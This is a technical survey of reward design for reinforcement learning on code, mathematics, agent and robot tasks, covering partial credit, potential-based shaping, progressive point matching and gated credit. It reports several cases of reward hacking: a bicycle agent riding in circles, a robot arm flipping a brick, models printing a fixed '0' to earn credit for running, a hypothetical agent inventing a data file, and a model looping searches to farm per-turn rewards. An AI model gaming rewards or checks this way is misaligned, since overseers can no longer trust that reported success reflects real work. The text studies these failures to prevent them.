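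*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports a LiveCodeBench score of 61.0 when the reward is the pass rate and 59.2 when it is all-or-nothing. It attributes the difference to learning from partly correct programs and to less noisy gradients, particularly early in training, when complete solutions are rare.

Both differences are about two points, small enough to depend on the details of a particular training run. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison. They trained three models on about 3,500 problems and tested them on 403 others, changing only the reward. They used GRPO and, for one model, also RLOO, a similar method that compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved in one attempt and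 at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and method | One attempt, all tests | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, all tests | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

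On single attempts, the two rewards were nearly equal, except for Qwen3-4B, which did better with the all-or-nothing reward. With 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing reward was ahead by about two points in every row, a difference of only seven to nine problems. Rewarding the pass rate did speed up early learning under GRPO, but much less under RLOO, perhaps because GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between partly correct programs.

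Li and colleagues also tried giving more weight to harder tests, and switching from the pass rate to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training. Neither clearly beat using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. But Shang and colleagues cite an experiment in which starting with partial credit and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward did better than using the all-or-nothing reward alone. The model in that experiment almost never produced a fully correct answer at the start. The models of Li and colleagues could already solve many of their problems, so they had less need for partial credit early in training.

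### Why passing more tests isn't always progress

The pass rate did produce more varied rewards. Li and colleagues found that 77.5% of the groups whose rewards were not all equal contained at least three different values. To find out why this didn't help more, they took 392 problems on which no rollout in the group had passed every test, and obtained a correct solution to each from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then made one small GRPO update using the pass rates and measured whether the correct solution became more probable. Its probability barely changed, because some rollouts raised it and others lowered it, and these effects largely cancelled out.

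The all-or-nothing reward would have produced no update on these groups, so the small gain in pass rate here came at no loss compared with that reward. The measurement may also understate progress, because it is based on one correct solution written by another model and could miss improvement towards a different correct program.

One of their examples shows how the pass rate can mislead. The problem gives a grid of numbers and asks, for each one, for the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the numbers into one enormous product, then divided it by each entry in turn. This approach is too slow to pass every test, but the program passed 84% of them before it ran out of time. Another program took a better approach but contained a logical error. It passed fewer tests and so earned a lower reward, although it was closer to a correct solution.

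Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to sort the failed programs for all 392 problems into near misses and programs with the wrong approach. Both kinds were present for 318 problems, and in 116 of these (36%) the best program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best near miss. The share ranged from 29% to 37% when they changed the instructions or used GPT-5.4 as the judge. They also found that GRPO would reinforce a program with the wrong approach while discouraging a near miss 57% of the time with the original judge and instructions, but only 22% to 27% of the time with GPT-5.4. The conflict therefore occurs with both judges, but its frequency is uncertain.

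A partial reward can do more damage when it rewards something trivial. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B to write programs in the language Lua. A program earned 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for running without an error but giving a wrong answer. A correct program has to run without an error, but a program that ignores the problem can do that too. The models learned to submit "drafts" that only printed a fixed string such as "0", and they solved fewer Lua problems than a sister model trained on Fortran.

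One way to limit the problem is to reward mediocre programs less. *RefineRL* (2026) proposes a reward that counts the tests a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total number of tests and squares the result. A program that passes the first half of the tests and then fails gets 0.25 instead of 0.5, and one that passes the first 90% gets 0.81. The analysis of mediocre outputs supports lowering their reward, but the reward now depends on the order of the tests, so a program that fails only the first test gets 0.

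Partial credit copes better with faulty tests than an all-or-nothing reward does, regardless of how much the model has learned. In the training data for *X-Coder* (2026), about 5.3% of the tests had the wrong expected output. If a problem has 20 tests and the errors are independent, there is only a 34% chance that all 20 are right. A correct program would earn 0 on the other two thirds of such problems under the all-or-nothing reward, but its pass rate would average about 0.95 across all such problems. Rollouts of the same problem also share the same tests, so a faulty test affects the advantages only if it lowers some rollouts' scores more than others, for example by penalising correct programs more than incorrect ones.

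### Whether the best reward depends on model size

The right amount of partial credit may also depend on the model's size. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, reports that smaller models benefit from rewards that change in stages, while larger ones learn faster from simpler, dense rewards. This finding comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the TravelPlanner benchmark in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. In TravelPlanner, an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary that must satisfy common-sense rules, such as containing no invented places, and the user's requirements, such as a budget.

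Wu and colleagues compared four rewards. The dense reward adds up the fraction of checks passed in each of these two categories, a bonus for passing every check in a category, and a bonus for complete success. The semi-sparse reward keeps only the bonuses. The sparse reward is given only for complete success, and the staged reward starts dense and becomes sparse during training. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test tasks on which each model succeeded completely. The first row gives the results after training on examples of successful itineraries but before reinforcement learning.

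| Reward | 1.5B parameters | 3B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The staged reward did best for the two smaller models and the dense reward for the largest, but each led the runner-up by less than two points. With 1,000 test tasks, chance can easily produce a gap that small. The staged reward went from slightly ahead of the dense reward in the smaller models to 5.8 points behind it in the largest, which is the best evidence that model size matters. The sparse reward never did best, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that rewarding only the outcome is insufficient, but it was within 3.3 points of the best reward at every model size.

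The sparse reward probably did so well because the models could already complete some of the tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, all eight rollouts in a group would fail 56% of the time for the smallest model and 17% of the time for the largest. Larger models started with higher success rates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of initial ability. The theory of mediocre outputs suggests that the important factor is how often the model produces partial and complete solutions at the start, which depends on the task as well as the model's size. Wu and colleagues tested no models larger than 7 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the much larger models that leading companies train.

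Training with the dense reward also made the 7B model worse at a task outside travel planning. Wu and colleagues had the models answer seven sets of factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The 7B model averaged 41.9% before reinforcement learning, 36.7% after training with the dense reward and 42.9% with the semi-sparse one. They conclude that very dense rewards make a model specialise too narrowly in the training task. But density can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse reward also lowered the 7B model's average, to 38.7%, and the smallest model did better on these questions with the dense reward than with the sparse or staged one.

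## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the best strategy

With independent partial credit, a model can collect most of the reward without finishing the task. Researchers had the same problem in the 1990s when training robots and simulated vehicles. Their agents finished a task too rarely to learn from it, so the researchers added smaller rewards for progress, a method called reward shaping. Some agents then collected these rewards without finishing the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that can't change which strategy is best. However, with this form, a failed attempt loses all the extra reward it earned along the way.

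### Agents that lived off the extra rewards

In the best-known case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Suppose a circle takes the agent through points roughly 100, 90, 80 and 90 metres from the goal, and the reward is 1 for every 10 metres gained. The agent then earns 2 per lap for as long as it keeps circling.

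Rewards for subgoals can fail in a similar way. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward only for the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, so the researchers added a reward of 0.25 for grasping the brick. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, which should have been possible only if the arm was holding it. But in one version they measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. In another, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. In a third, it learned a grip that earned the reward but was unsuitable for stacking. The arm eventually learned the whole task from a more carefully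 designed set of intermediate rewards.

Even a small intermediate reward can change the best strategy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an example with a waiting state that gives a reward of 0, an intermediate state that gives −1 per step, and a goal that gives a large reward but sends the agent back to the waiting state, which takes a long time to leave. Suppose the goal gives 20, the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state at each step, and the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1. An agent that heads for the goal collects 21 in an average round of 102 steps, or about 0.2 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state collects 1 per step, so staying is the best strategy under the mistaken reward. Under the true reward, staying gives −1 per step, the worst possible average.

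This example requires that the agent can stay at the intermediate state and return to the goal only rarely. In most language-model tasks, the rollout ends when the agent finishes, and a checker can avoid rewarding the same subgoal twice. But unintended solutions remain common. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour, many recounted by the researchers involved. They argue that large models trained on internet data have not removed the problem and can make it worse.

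### Paying for changes in a score

The solution that Ng and colleagues found starts from a potential, written Φ, which is a score for the current state of the task. It might be the distance covered towards the goal or the number of subgoals achieved. Chen and colleagues use one that weights subgoals by the dependency graph. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

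F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues note that developers commonly set γ to 1 for language models. The extra reward is then the change in the potential.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that adding F to the original reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any function Φ of the state. It also proves a converse, that any other change except rescaling the original reward can make a worse policy look best in some task. A designer who makes such a change therefore needs to know more about the task.

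The proof adds up the extra rewards over a whole rollout. If the rollout passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do the terms for every other state between the first and the last. What remains is

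γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state is fixed before it acts. If the potential of the final state is 0, the extra total is −Φ(s₀) for every rollout. Shaping then changes the expected reward of every strategy by the same amount, so the ranking of strategies doesn't change. The same reasoning applies from any later state, so the best action in each state also stays the same. In a task that never ends, γ has to be below 1, and the term γ^N Φ(s_N) approaches 0 as N grows if the potential is bounded.

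In the bicycle example, let Φ be how much closer the agent is to the goal than at the start, in units of 10 metres. Over one lap, Φ goes from 0 to 1, 2, 1 and back to 0. With γ = 1, the extra rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to 0. With γ = 0.9, they are 0.9, 0.8, −1.1 and −1. Discounted to the start of the lap, these become 0.90, 0.72, −0.89 and −0.73, which also add up to 0.

A reward that satisfied the theorem would also have kept the faulty measurement from making brick-flipping the robot arm's best strategy. If the potential is wrongly high for a flipped brick, the arm gains 0.25 when it flips the brick but loses that 0.25 by the end of the attempt. Flipping could still waste training time.

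### Why a failed attempt keeps nothing

All of this requires the potential to be 0 wherever a rollout stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where breaking this rule changes the best strategy. From one state, the agent can end the task in two ways. The first ending has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1 and a potential of 0 before the move, the agent receives 1,000 for the first ending and 110 for the second, so it learns to prefer the first. Cancelling the extra reward on the last step isn't enough, because the states just before the two endings could have equally misleading potentials.

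The final potential has to be 0 whether a rollout ends in success, giving up or running out of steps. If a state ends one rollout but not another, its potential has to be 0 only in the rollout that ends there. Grześ also shows that, without discounting, the final potential can be another constant if it is the same for every ending, since only differences between endings affect which strategy is best. Under either rule, a failure can't end with more potential than a success.

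Suppose that in the sales task, agent D downloads and cleans the real data, then gets the forecast wrong and ends the attempt. Let the potential be 1/4 for each subgoal an agent has really achieved, with γ = 1 and an all-or-nothing reward for finishing. The table shows the combined reward at each step.

| Agent | Download | Clean | Forecast | Report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stops at once | 0 | | | | 0 |
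| D fails at the forecast | +1/4 | +1/4 | −1/2 | | 0 |
| C finishes | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1 − 3/4 = +1/4 | 1 |

D earns 1/2 for its correct work and loses that 1/2 when the attempt ends, so it ends with the same total as A, which never obtained any data. The totals are the same as under the all-or-nothing reward. Basic GRPO uses only the totals, so potential-based shaping has no effect on it, and a group in which every rollout fails still produces no gradient.

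Shaping makes a difference only when the trainer scores steps separately. If each step's score is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, D's download scores 0, its cleaning −1/4 and its forecast −1/2. The forecast, where D went wrong, gets most of the blame, but the correct cleaning gets some too. C's download, cleaning, forecast and report score 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each step's score is the outcome minus the potential just before the step, so the potential is a comparison level that rises with progress. This can make the updates less noisy on tasks that the model sometimes finishes. On a task it never finishes, every strategy has the same expected total, so the updates average to zero.

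### The best strategy and the path to it

Shaping did help earlier agents, many of which stored a Q-value for each action in each state. A Q-value estimates the reward that will follow an action, and these agents usually chose the action with the highest estimate. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that shaping such an agent produces the same updates as giving it starting Q-values based on the potential. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start by sending it to promising states first. Grześ notes that the ideal potential is the true value of each state, meaning the reward that the best strategy would earn from there. GRPO stores no Q-values, so shaping can't help it in this way.

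This equivalence also shows the limits of the guarantee, because learning from a bad starting estimate can take a very long time, even if the agent would eventually correct it. The theorem covers which finished strategy is best and gives no bound on how long training takes to find it. If training ends early, the model may have a strategy that is not the best under either the original or the shaped reward.

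The cancellation in the proof is exact, so small changes to the rewards can also break it. Trainers sometimes clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If they raise all negative rewards to 0, the bicycle again earns 2 per lap and agent D keeps its 1/2. A symmetric range can also cause problems. Suppose the potential counts ten subgoals and the trainer clips every reward to between −1 and 1. A rollout that achieves nine subgoals and then fails should earn 9 and lose 9, but clipping reduces the loss to 1, so the rollout ends with 8.

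Extra rewards can change the best strategy when the trainer discounts with a γ below 1 but leaves γ out of the shaping formula. With γ = 0.9 and an extra reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the gains on the first half of a bicycle lap count for more than the losses on the second half, because they come earlier. The lap then earns 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73, or about 0.36. Grześ's analysis shows more generally that without γ, the guarantee holds only if the designer fits the extra rewards to how the particular task behaves.

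Group normalisation is harmless when it acts on whole rollouts from the same start, because it treats rollouts with equal totals equally, but not when it acts on single steps, as in the process-reward version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes. In a group of A, C and D, the eight step rewards in the table have a mean of 1/8 and a standard deviation of 1/4. A reward of 1/4 becomes +0.5, a reward of 0 becomes −0.5, and D's final −1/2 becomes −2.5. Each step is then scored by the sum of the normalised rewards from that step onward, so D's download gets −1.5 and A's immediate stop gets −0.5. Both rollouts had a total of 0, but the trainer subtracted the mean three times from D and only once from A. Training would therefore discourage a real download more strongly than giving up at the start.

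### Letting failures keep their credit

Progressive point matching, the method with which Fu and colleagues trained models on long problems, drops the requirement that a failure hand back its potential. The score φ(s) is the number of the reference solution's n intermediate results, or points, that the rollout has reached by state s, counting the goal as the last point. Each segment earns the increase:

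segment reward = φ(after the segment) − φ(before it)

Fu and colleagues point out that, until the rollout ends, this matches potential-based shaping with γ = 1. The difference is that an unsuccessful rollout keeps its score at the end. The segment rewards therefore add up to φ(s_T), the number of points reached by the final state s_T. Agent D would keep 2 of its 4 points and A would have none, so the trainer could compare them even in a group without a success.

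Without the requirement, the theorem of Ng and colleagues no longer applies, and counting points can favour the wrong strategy. A model might solve a problem by a shorter route than the reference solution and reach only a few of the reference's points. A failed attempt that follows the reference almost to the end would earn more than this correct solution.

Fu and colleagues prevent this with a rule they call shortcutting, which uses the dependency graph. A point counts as reached if the rollout has reached all the points that depend on it. Every point is a prerequisite of the goal, directly or indirectly, so reaching the goal counts as reaching all n points, whatever route the model took.

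According to their Proposition 4.1, if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, then progressive point matching and the all-or-nothing reward have the same optimal policies.

The total reward φ(s_T) always lies between 0 and n. With shortcutting, a rollout that reaches the goal gets n, and one that misses it gets less, because the goal is itself one of the points. A policy's expected reward is therefore n exactly when it reaches the goal with probability 1. The all-or-nothing reward has its maximum expected value of 1 under the same condition. By assumption, some policy meets this condition, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

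This guarantee is weaker than the one for potential-based shaping, which preserves the order of all strategies, because the proposition covers only perfect ones. Suppose one strategy always completes the first three subgoals of the sales task but never the report, while another finishes the whole task 60% of the time and achieves nothing otherwise. The first earns 0.75 of the points and the second averages 0.6. If no strategy can finish more than 60% of the time, the one that never finishes becomes optimal. Even if a perfect strategy exists, a model that is still far from it may learn to settle for the first three subgoals. A separate reward for finishing would reverse the order in this example if it were worth more than 0.25.

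The assumption can fail because the task is impossible, as when the sales file doesn't exist, or because the rollout is too short. Fu and colleagues expect that under a very tight token limit, the best a model can do is collect as many points as possible. They consider the limit generous enough for the proposition to apply to their synthetic tasks, such as the chains of matrix operations. It doesn't apply to their hard mathematics problems, so the guarantee mostly didn't cover the training that was effective on problems with almost no successes.

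The method also assumes that progress is permanent, which is reasonable for a mathematical argument because a model can always go back to a lemma it has proved. But an agent can overwrite a file it downloaded, and a progress count that never falls would still give credit for the lost data.

### A legitimate shortcut and an invented file

Suppose the reference solution to the sales task starts with a raw file from the company's website, but agent E finds that the company also publishes a clean monthly table. E uses the table, makes a correct forecast and writes the report. Because E never had the raw file, a plain count gives it 3 points out of 4, the same as an agent that does the first three steps but writes no report. Shortcutting correctly gives E all 4 points, because the clean data make the raw file unnecessary.

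Agent B's invented file fails only the download check, since the checks on its later steps again look only at form. The rule still counts the download as reached, because every step that depends on it appears to have been reached. B therefore earns 4 points out of 4, compared with 3/4 of the reward under independent partial credit. C earns no more, so training reinforces inventing a file as strongly as finding the genuine one.

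Fixing only the final check doesn't solve this. If the forecast and the report have to match the true figures but the cleaning check still tests only the table's form, B passes the cleaning check and also receives credit for the download. B then earns half the reward, twice what it would get from independent credit. Shortcutting is safe only if no agent can pass a later check without the real prerequisite or a genuine substitute for it. A cleaning check that compares the table with the company's true monthly sales meets this condition, because it accepts E's table and rejects B's.

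The matrix task that Fu and colleagues used comes close to meeting this condition, since a program compares each result with the correct matrix and a wrong operation usually spoils the ones after it. For ordinary mathematics, they used a Gemini judge. To choose its instructions, they gave the model being trained longer and longer openings of a correct solution and checked whether the judge's scores rose with the model's success rate. The chosen instructions produced a rank correlation of 0.856, compared with 0.768 for a standard grading prompt. But all these openings contained genuine work, so a high correlation doesn't show that the judge would reject an invented intermediate result. Fu and colleagues also suggest testing a judge on a few solutions that go wrong at a known place, which would come closer to showing this.

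When the download check fails and the cleaning check passes, the trainer has to decide which check to rely on. Shortcutting uses the later check and gives credit for the download. Gated credit uses the earlier one and withholds credit for the cleaning. This stops B, but it also denies E its reward unless the download check accepts the published table as a substitute.

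## Paying for a step only after its prerequisites are met

Two studies from 2026 trained models with and without gated credit, which rewards a subgoal only if all its prerequisites have been met. The gate raised average accuracy by almost six percentage points in the study on mathematics, and the success rate by about one point in the study on robot tasks. However, one mistaken check or one wrong arrow in the dependency graph can make the gate withhold the reward for good work.

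### Gating a chain or a graph

For a chain, gating replaces each check cᵢ in the weighted sum with the product of all the checks up to that point:

gᵢ = c₁ × c₂ × … × cᵢ

reward = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Each check is 0 or 1, so gᵢ is 1 only if steps 1 to i all pass. The reward then depends only on how many steps the agent passes before its first failure. With four equally weighted steps, an agent that passes the first, second and fourth gets 1/2, while crediting each step independently would give it 3/4.

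A gate that withholds credit for a step until its prerequisites pass has no effect if the step can't pass without them. It affects only rollouts in which a later check passes after an earlier one has failed. Withholding credit is right if the agent guessed the later result, or if the later check tested only the form of the work. It is a mistake if the agent reached the result by another valid route, or if the earlier check was wrong.

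In a graph, each subgoal has its own set of prerequisites. *StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot packing a lunch. The robot has to open a box before adding chicken and an apple, in either order, and add both before closing the box. Under independent credit with equal weights, a robot that opened the empty box and closed it again would earn half the reward. Under the gate, it earns only the quarter for opening the box, but it can still earn the credit for closing if it reopens the box, adds both items and closes it again. Each subgoal earns its reward at most once, so the robot can't collect more by opening and closing the box repeatedly.

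*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes an older and more formal way to write such rules. A reward machine is an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Its current state records which stage of the task the agent has reached, and the reward for an action depends on that state. In the paper's simplest example, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The machine moves from its first state to its second when the agent picks up the coffee, and reaching the office earns a reward of 1 only in the second state.

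If the agent has to bring both coffee and mail, in either order, the reward machine needs four states before the delivery: neither item, coffee only, mail only, and both. Each further item doubles the number of states, so ten items need 1,024. A list of prerequisites needs only one entry per subgoal, but it can't express some rules that a reward machine can, such as loops or a choice between two routes.

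### A gate on sub-answers in mathematics

In SCOPE-RL, Liu and colleagues applied a chain gate to mathematics problems that the model solved less than half the time. Before training, another language model received each problem with its correct answer and wrote an average of about four sub-questions leading up to the original question. The model in training received the sub-questions without their answers, which only the checker used.

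For each problem, Qwen3-8B first made eight attempts at the original version. If fewer than half were correct, the trainer replaced them with eight new attempts that had the sub-questions in the prompt. The reward for the new attempts was

reward = ½ × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m)/m + ½ × g_m × c_final

where m is the number of sub-questions and c_final is 1 if the final answer is correct.

The gate also applies to the final answer. Suppose a problem has four sub-questions, and the model gets only the third one wrong and still reaches the correct final answer. It earns 0.25, the same as an attempt that gets nothing right after the second sub-question. With the same weights and no gate, it would earn 0.875.

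Liu and colleagues compared four ways of training the model, and the table gives its average accuracy on four sets of science and mathematics questions.

| Prompt for hard problems | What earned the reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | Final answer | 55.80 |
| With sub-questions | Final answer | 57.63 |
| With sub-questions | Each correct sub-answer, independently | 60.19 |
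| With sub-questions | Sub-answers and final answer, gated | 65.86 |

Adding the sub-questions to the prompt raised accuracy by 1.8 points, and rewarding the sub-answers independently added another 2.6. Rewarding each one only after its prerequisites were met added a further 5.7 points, more than half of the total gain.

The gate worked well only when the trainer chose the right problems for it. Liu and colleagues got an average accuracy of 58.54% when they used sub-questions on every problem and 58.88% when they chose problems by fixed difficulty labels. On a second training set, Big-Math, accuracy was 62.36% when they used sub-questions for problems the model solved less than half the time. Raising that threshold to three quarters lowered accuracy to 54.24%, barely above the 53.58% from ordinary GRPO. The gate withholds credit for a correct final answer unless the model also gives the expected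 sub-answers, so it may do more harm than good on problems the model can already solve fairly often.

The total gain also depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that adjusts its updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. Rewarding only the final answer gave 61.60% and the gated reward gave 66.04%, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.1 under GRPO.

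### A gate on a robot's subtasks

Yin and colleagues trained models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. One of their benchmarks, RoboCasa365, includes 16 relevant simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting leftovers in a bowl and the bowl in the fridge. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each instruction into subtasks and grouped them into stages. The robot could complete the subtasks within a stage in any order, but it had to finish them all before any subtask in the next stage earned credit. The simulator checked completion directly, for example by testing whether the chicken was inside the bowl.

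Finishing the whole task earned 2. Each subtask earned an amount that depended on how fast the robot completed it:

subtask reward = 0.6 / (1 + T/T_d)

T is the time since the last rewarded subtask, and T_d is the average time the subtask took in human demonstrations. A robot working at the demonstrators' pace earns 0.3 per subtask. Yin and colleagues call this adjustment "pacing".

They added the parts of the reward one at a time, using PPO to train the model GR00T-N1.5. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed the whole task on RoboCasa365 and LIBERO-Long, a set of easier tabletop tasks.

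| Reward | RoboCasa365 | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing only | 41.3 | 91.2 |
| With a fixed reward per subtask | 47.4 | 94.7 |
| With pacing | 47.9 | 95.9 |
| With pacing and gating | 49.2 | 96.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the ungated subtask rewards, and gating added another 1.3 points on RoboCasa365 and 0.5 on LIBERO-Long. The size of the subtask rewards mattered more than the gate. When Yin and colleagues replaced the demonstration times with an equal share of the time limit for each subtask, success on RoboCasa365 fell from 49.2% to 43.1% with the gate still in place.

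### Why the gate mattered more in mathematics

A gate makes a difference only when a later check passes after an earlier one has failed, and this was probably rarer in the kitchen. Many later subtasks are physically impossible without the earlier ones. For example, a kettle can't be on a lit burner unless it is on the stove. Six of the 16 tasks have no required order, so the gate has no effect on them. The robot had also learned from human demonstrations before this training, and people tend to do things in a workable order.

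Liu and colleagues added the gate partly because they expected the model to guess some later sub-answers correctly after getting earlier ones wrong. However, their audit suggests that withholding credit for these guesses wasn't the main reason the gate helped. Two annotators examined 200 of the chains and found that every later sub-question relied on an earlier result. If the sub-questions are that closely linked, few correct sub-answers should follow a wrong one, and a gate on the sub-answers alone would change little.

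The gate is more likely to have an effect on the final question, which asks for the answer to the original problem. The model can sometimes solve that problem in its own way while getting a sub-question wrong, and the gate then cancels the credit for the final answer. Some of the gate's benefit may therefore have come from pushing the model to work through the sub-questions properly, and not only from withholding reward for lucky guesses. Counting how often each kind of out-of-order success occurred during training would help to settle this.

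The two gates also controlled different shares of the reward. The robot received its 2 points for finishing, whatever it had earned for the subtasks. An average task had 2.4 subtasks, worth about 0.7 points in total at the demonstrators' pace, so the gate could affect only about a quarter of a successful attempt's reward. SCOPE-RL's gate applied to the entire reward on the hard problems.

The 1.3-point gain on the robot tasks may also be partly chance. Over three evaluations, the success rate of the gated policy had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. These evaluations retested a trained policy, so they don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training language models with modest hardware, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs that differed only in their random seed.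 To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points, a researcher needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

training runs with each reward, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 5, this is about 230 runs for a gain of 1.3 points and about 12 for a gain of 5.7. Robot training may vary less than Verma's runs did. The mathematics result is more likely to be real, but it comes from only 392 test problems, and the 60 problems from the AIME contests make up half of the average.

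### When progress earns too much

A gate ensures that the agent collects rewards in the right order, but it doesn't limit how much the agent can collect without finishing the task. Yin and colleagues varied the average number of subtasks per task from 0 to 52 and trained a separate policy for each setting, keeping the gate on throughout.

| Average number of subtasks | Success on RoboCasa365 (%) |
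|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 |
| 1 | 45.9 |
| 2.4 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 46.6 |
| 14 | 44.1 |
| 29 | 43.6 |
| 52 | 37.6 |

Rewarding a single subtask per task gave more than half of the largest gain. With 52, the policy did worse than with no subtask rewards. At that level, the task of storing the leftovers had ten or eleven checkpoints for each of its six main steps, including several for moving the gripper gradually closer to the chicken.

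Yin and colleagues found two causes for the decline. First, adding subtasks raises the total reward for partial progress. At the demonstrators' pace, completing 14 subtasks earns about 4.2 and completing 52 earns about 15.6, compared with 2 for finishing the task. When the researchers kept the 14 subtasks but capped their total reward, success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%. Second, finer checkpoints reward the robot before it has achieved anything useful. To test this separately, the researchers kept 5 subtasks but moved almost all of the rewards earlier in the same movement, for example from when the robot had grasped a straw to partway through the grasp. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%.

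In some rollouts, the policies collected intermediate rewards and then did nothing until time ran out. Pacing shrinks the reward for the next subtask over time, which discourages delay, but a robot that is unlikely to complete another subtask loses little by stopping. The gate can't prevent this, because the robot completed the earlier subtasks in the right order. StructRL lets failed attempts keep their intermediate rewards, so it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

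Another remedy reverses the gate, so that rewards for individual steps count only if the outcome is good enough. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, tried this with a small model that repaired software. The model could earn up to 0.4 per turn for correctly formatted and executed tool calls. It earned 10 for a repair that passed the tests and 0 for one that failed. It lost 1 for submitting no changes and 2 for never submitting.

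When the researchers simply added these rewards together, the model learned to run the same search command until it reached the 15-turn limit. Under their scoring, this earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while submitting a failed repair after five turns earns 2. The share of attempts in which the model submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% after 100 training steps.

With the reverse gate, repeating the search earned −2, and the submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 steps. But the model changed code in only 22.4% of attempts and solved 0.2% of the problems, the same as before training. It had mostly learned to submit, which raised its score even when it had changed no code. With a stricter gate, which counted the step rewards only when the repair passed the tests, submissions and code changes improved more slowly because the model's repairs almost never passed.

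A gate on the final outcome is better suited to qualities that matter only when the task succeeds. Verma trained a search agent with extra rewards for qualities such as basing its answers on sources and keeping costs low. When Verma simply added these to the reward for a correct answer, accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the total reward held steady. Multiplying the extra rewards by a factor that rises with the quality of the answer fixed the problem. But this kind of gate doesn't help a model that never succeeds.

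### When the gate is wrong

A false negative, in which a checker rejects correct work, does more harm under a gate because it also cancels the credit for later steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers accept only 86–93% of correct mathematics answers on average. These checkers often reject answers in an unexpected format or notation.

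Suppose each check in a SCOPE-RL problem with four sub-questions independently rejects 10% of correct answers. A fully correct attempt then passes all five checks only 59% of the time, and its average reward is 0.68, compared with 0.90 under independent credit. If the checker rejects only the first sub-answer, the attempt earns 0 under the gate, the same as an attempt that got everything wrong. Rejecting only the final answer leaves it with 0.5, with or without the gate. Reducing the later credit instead of cancelling it would reduce the reward lost to an early false negative.

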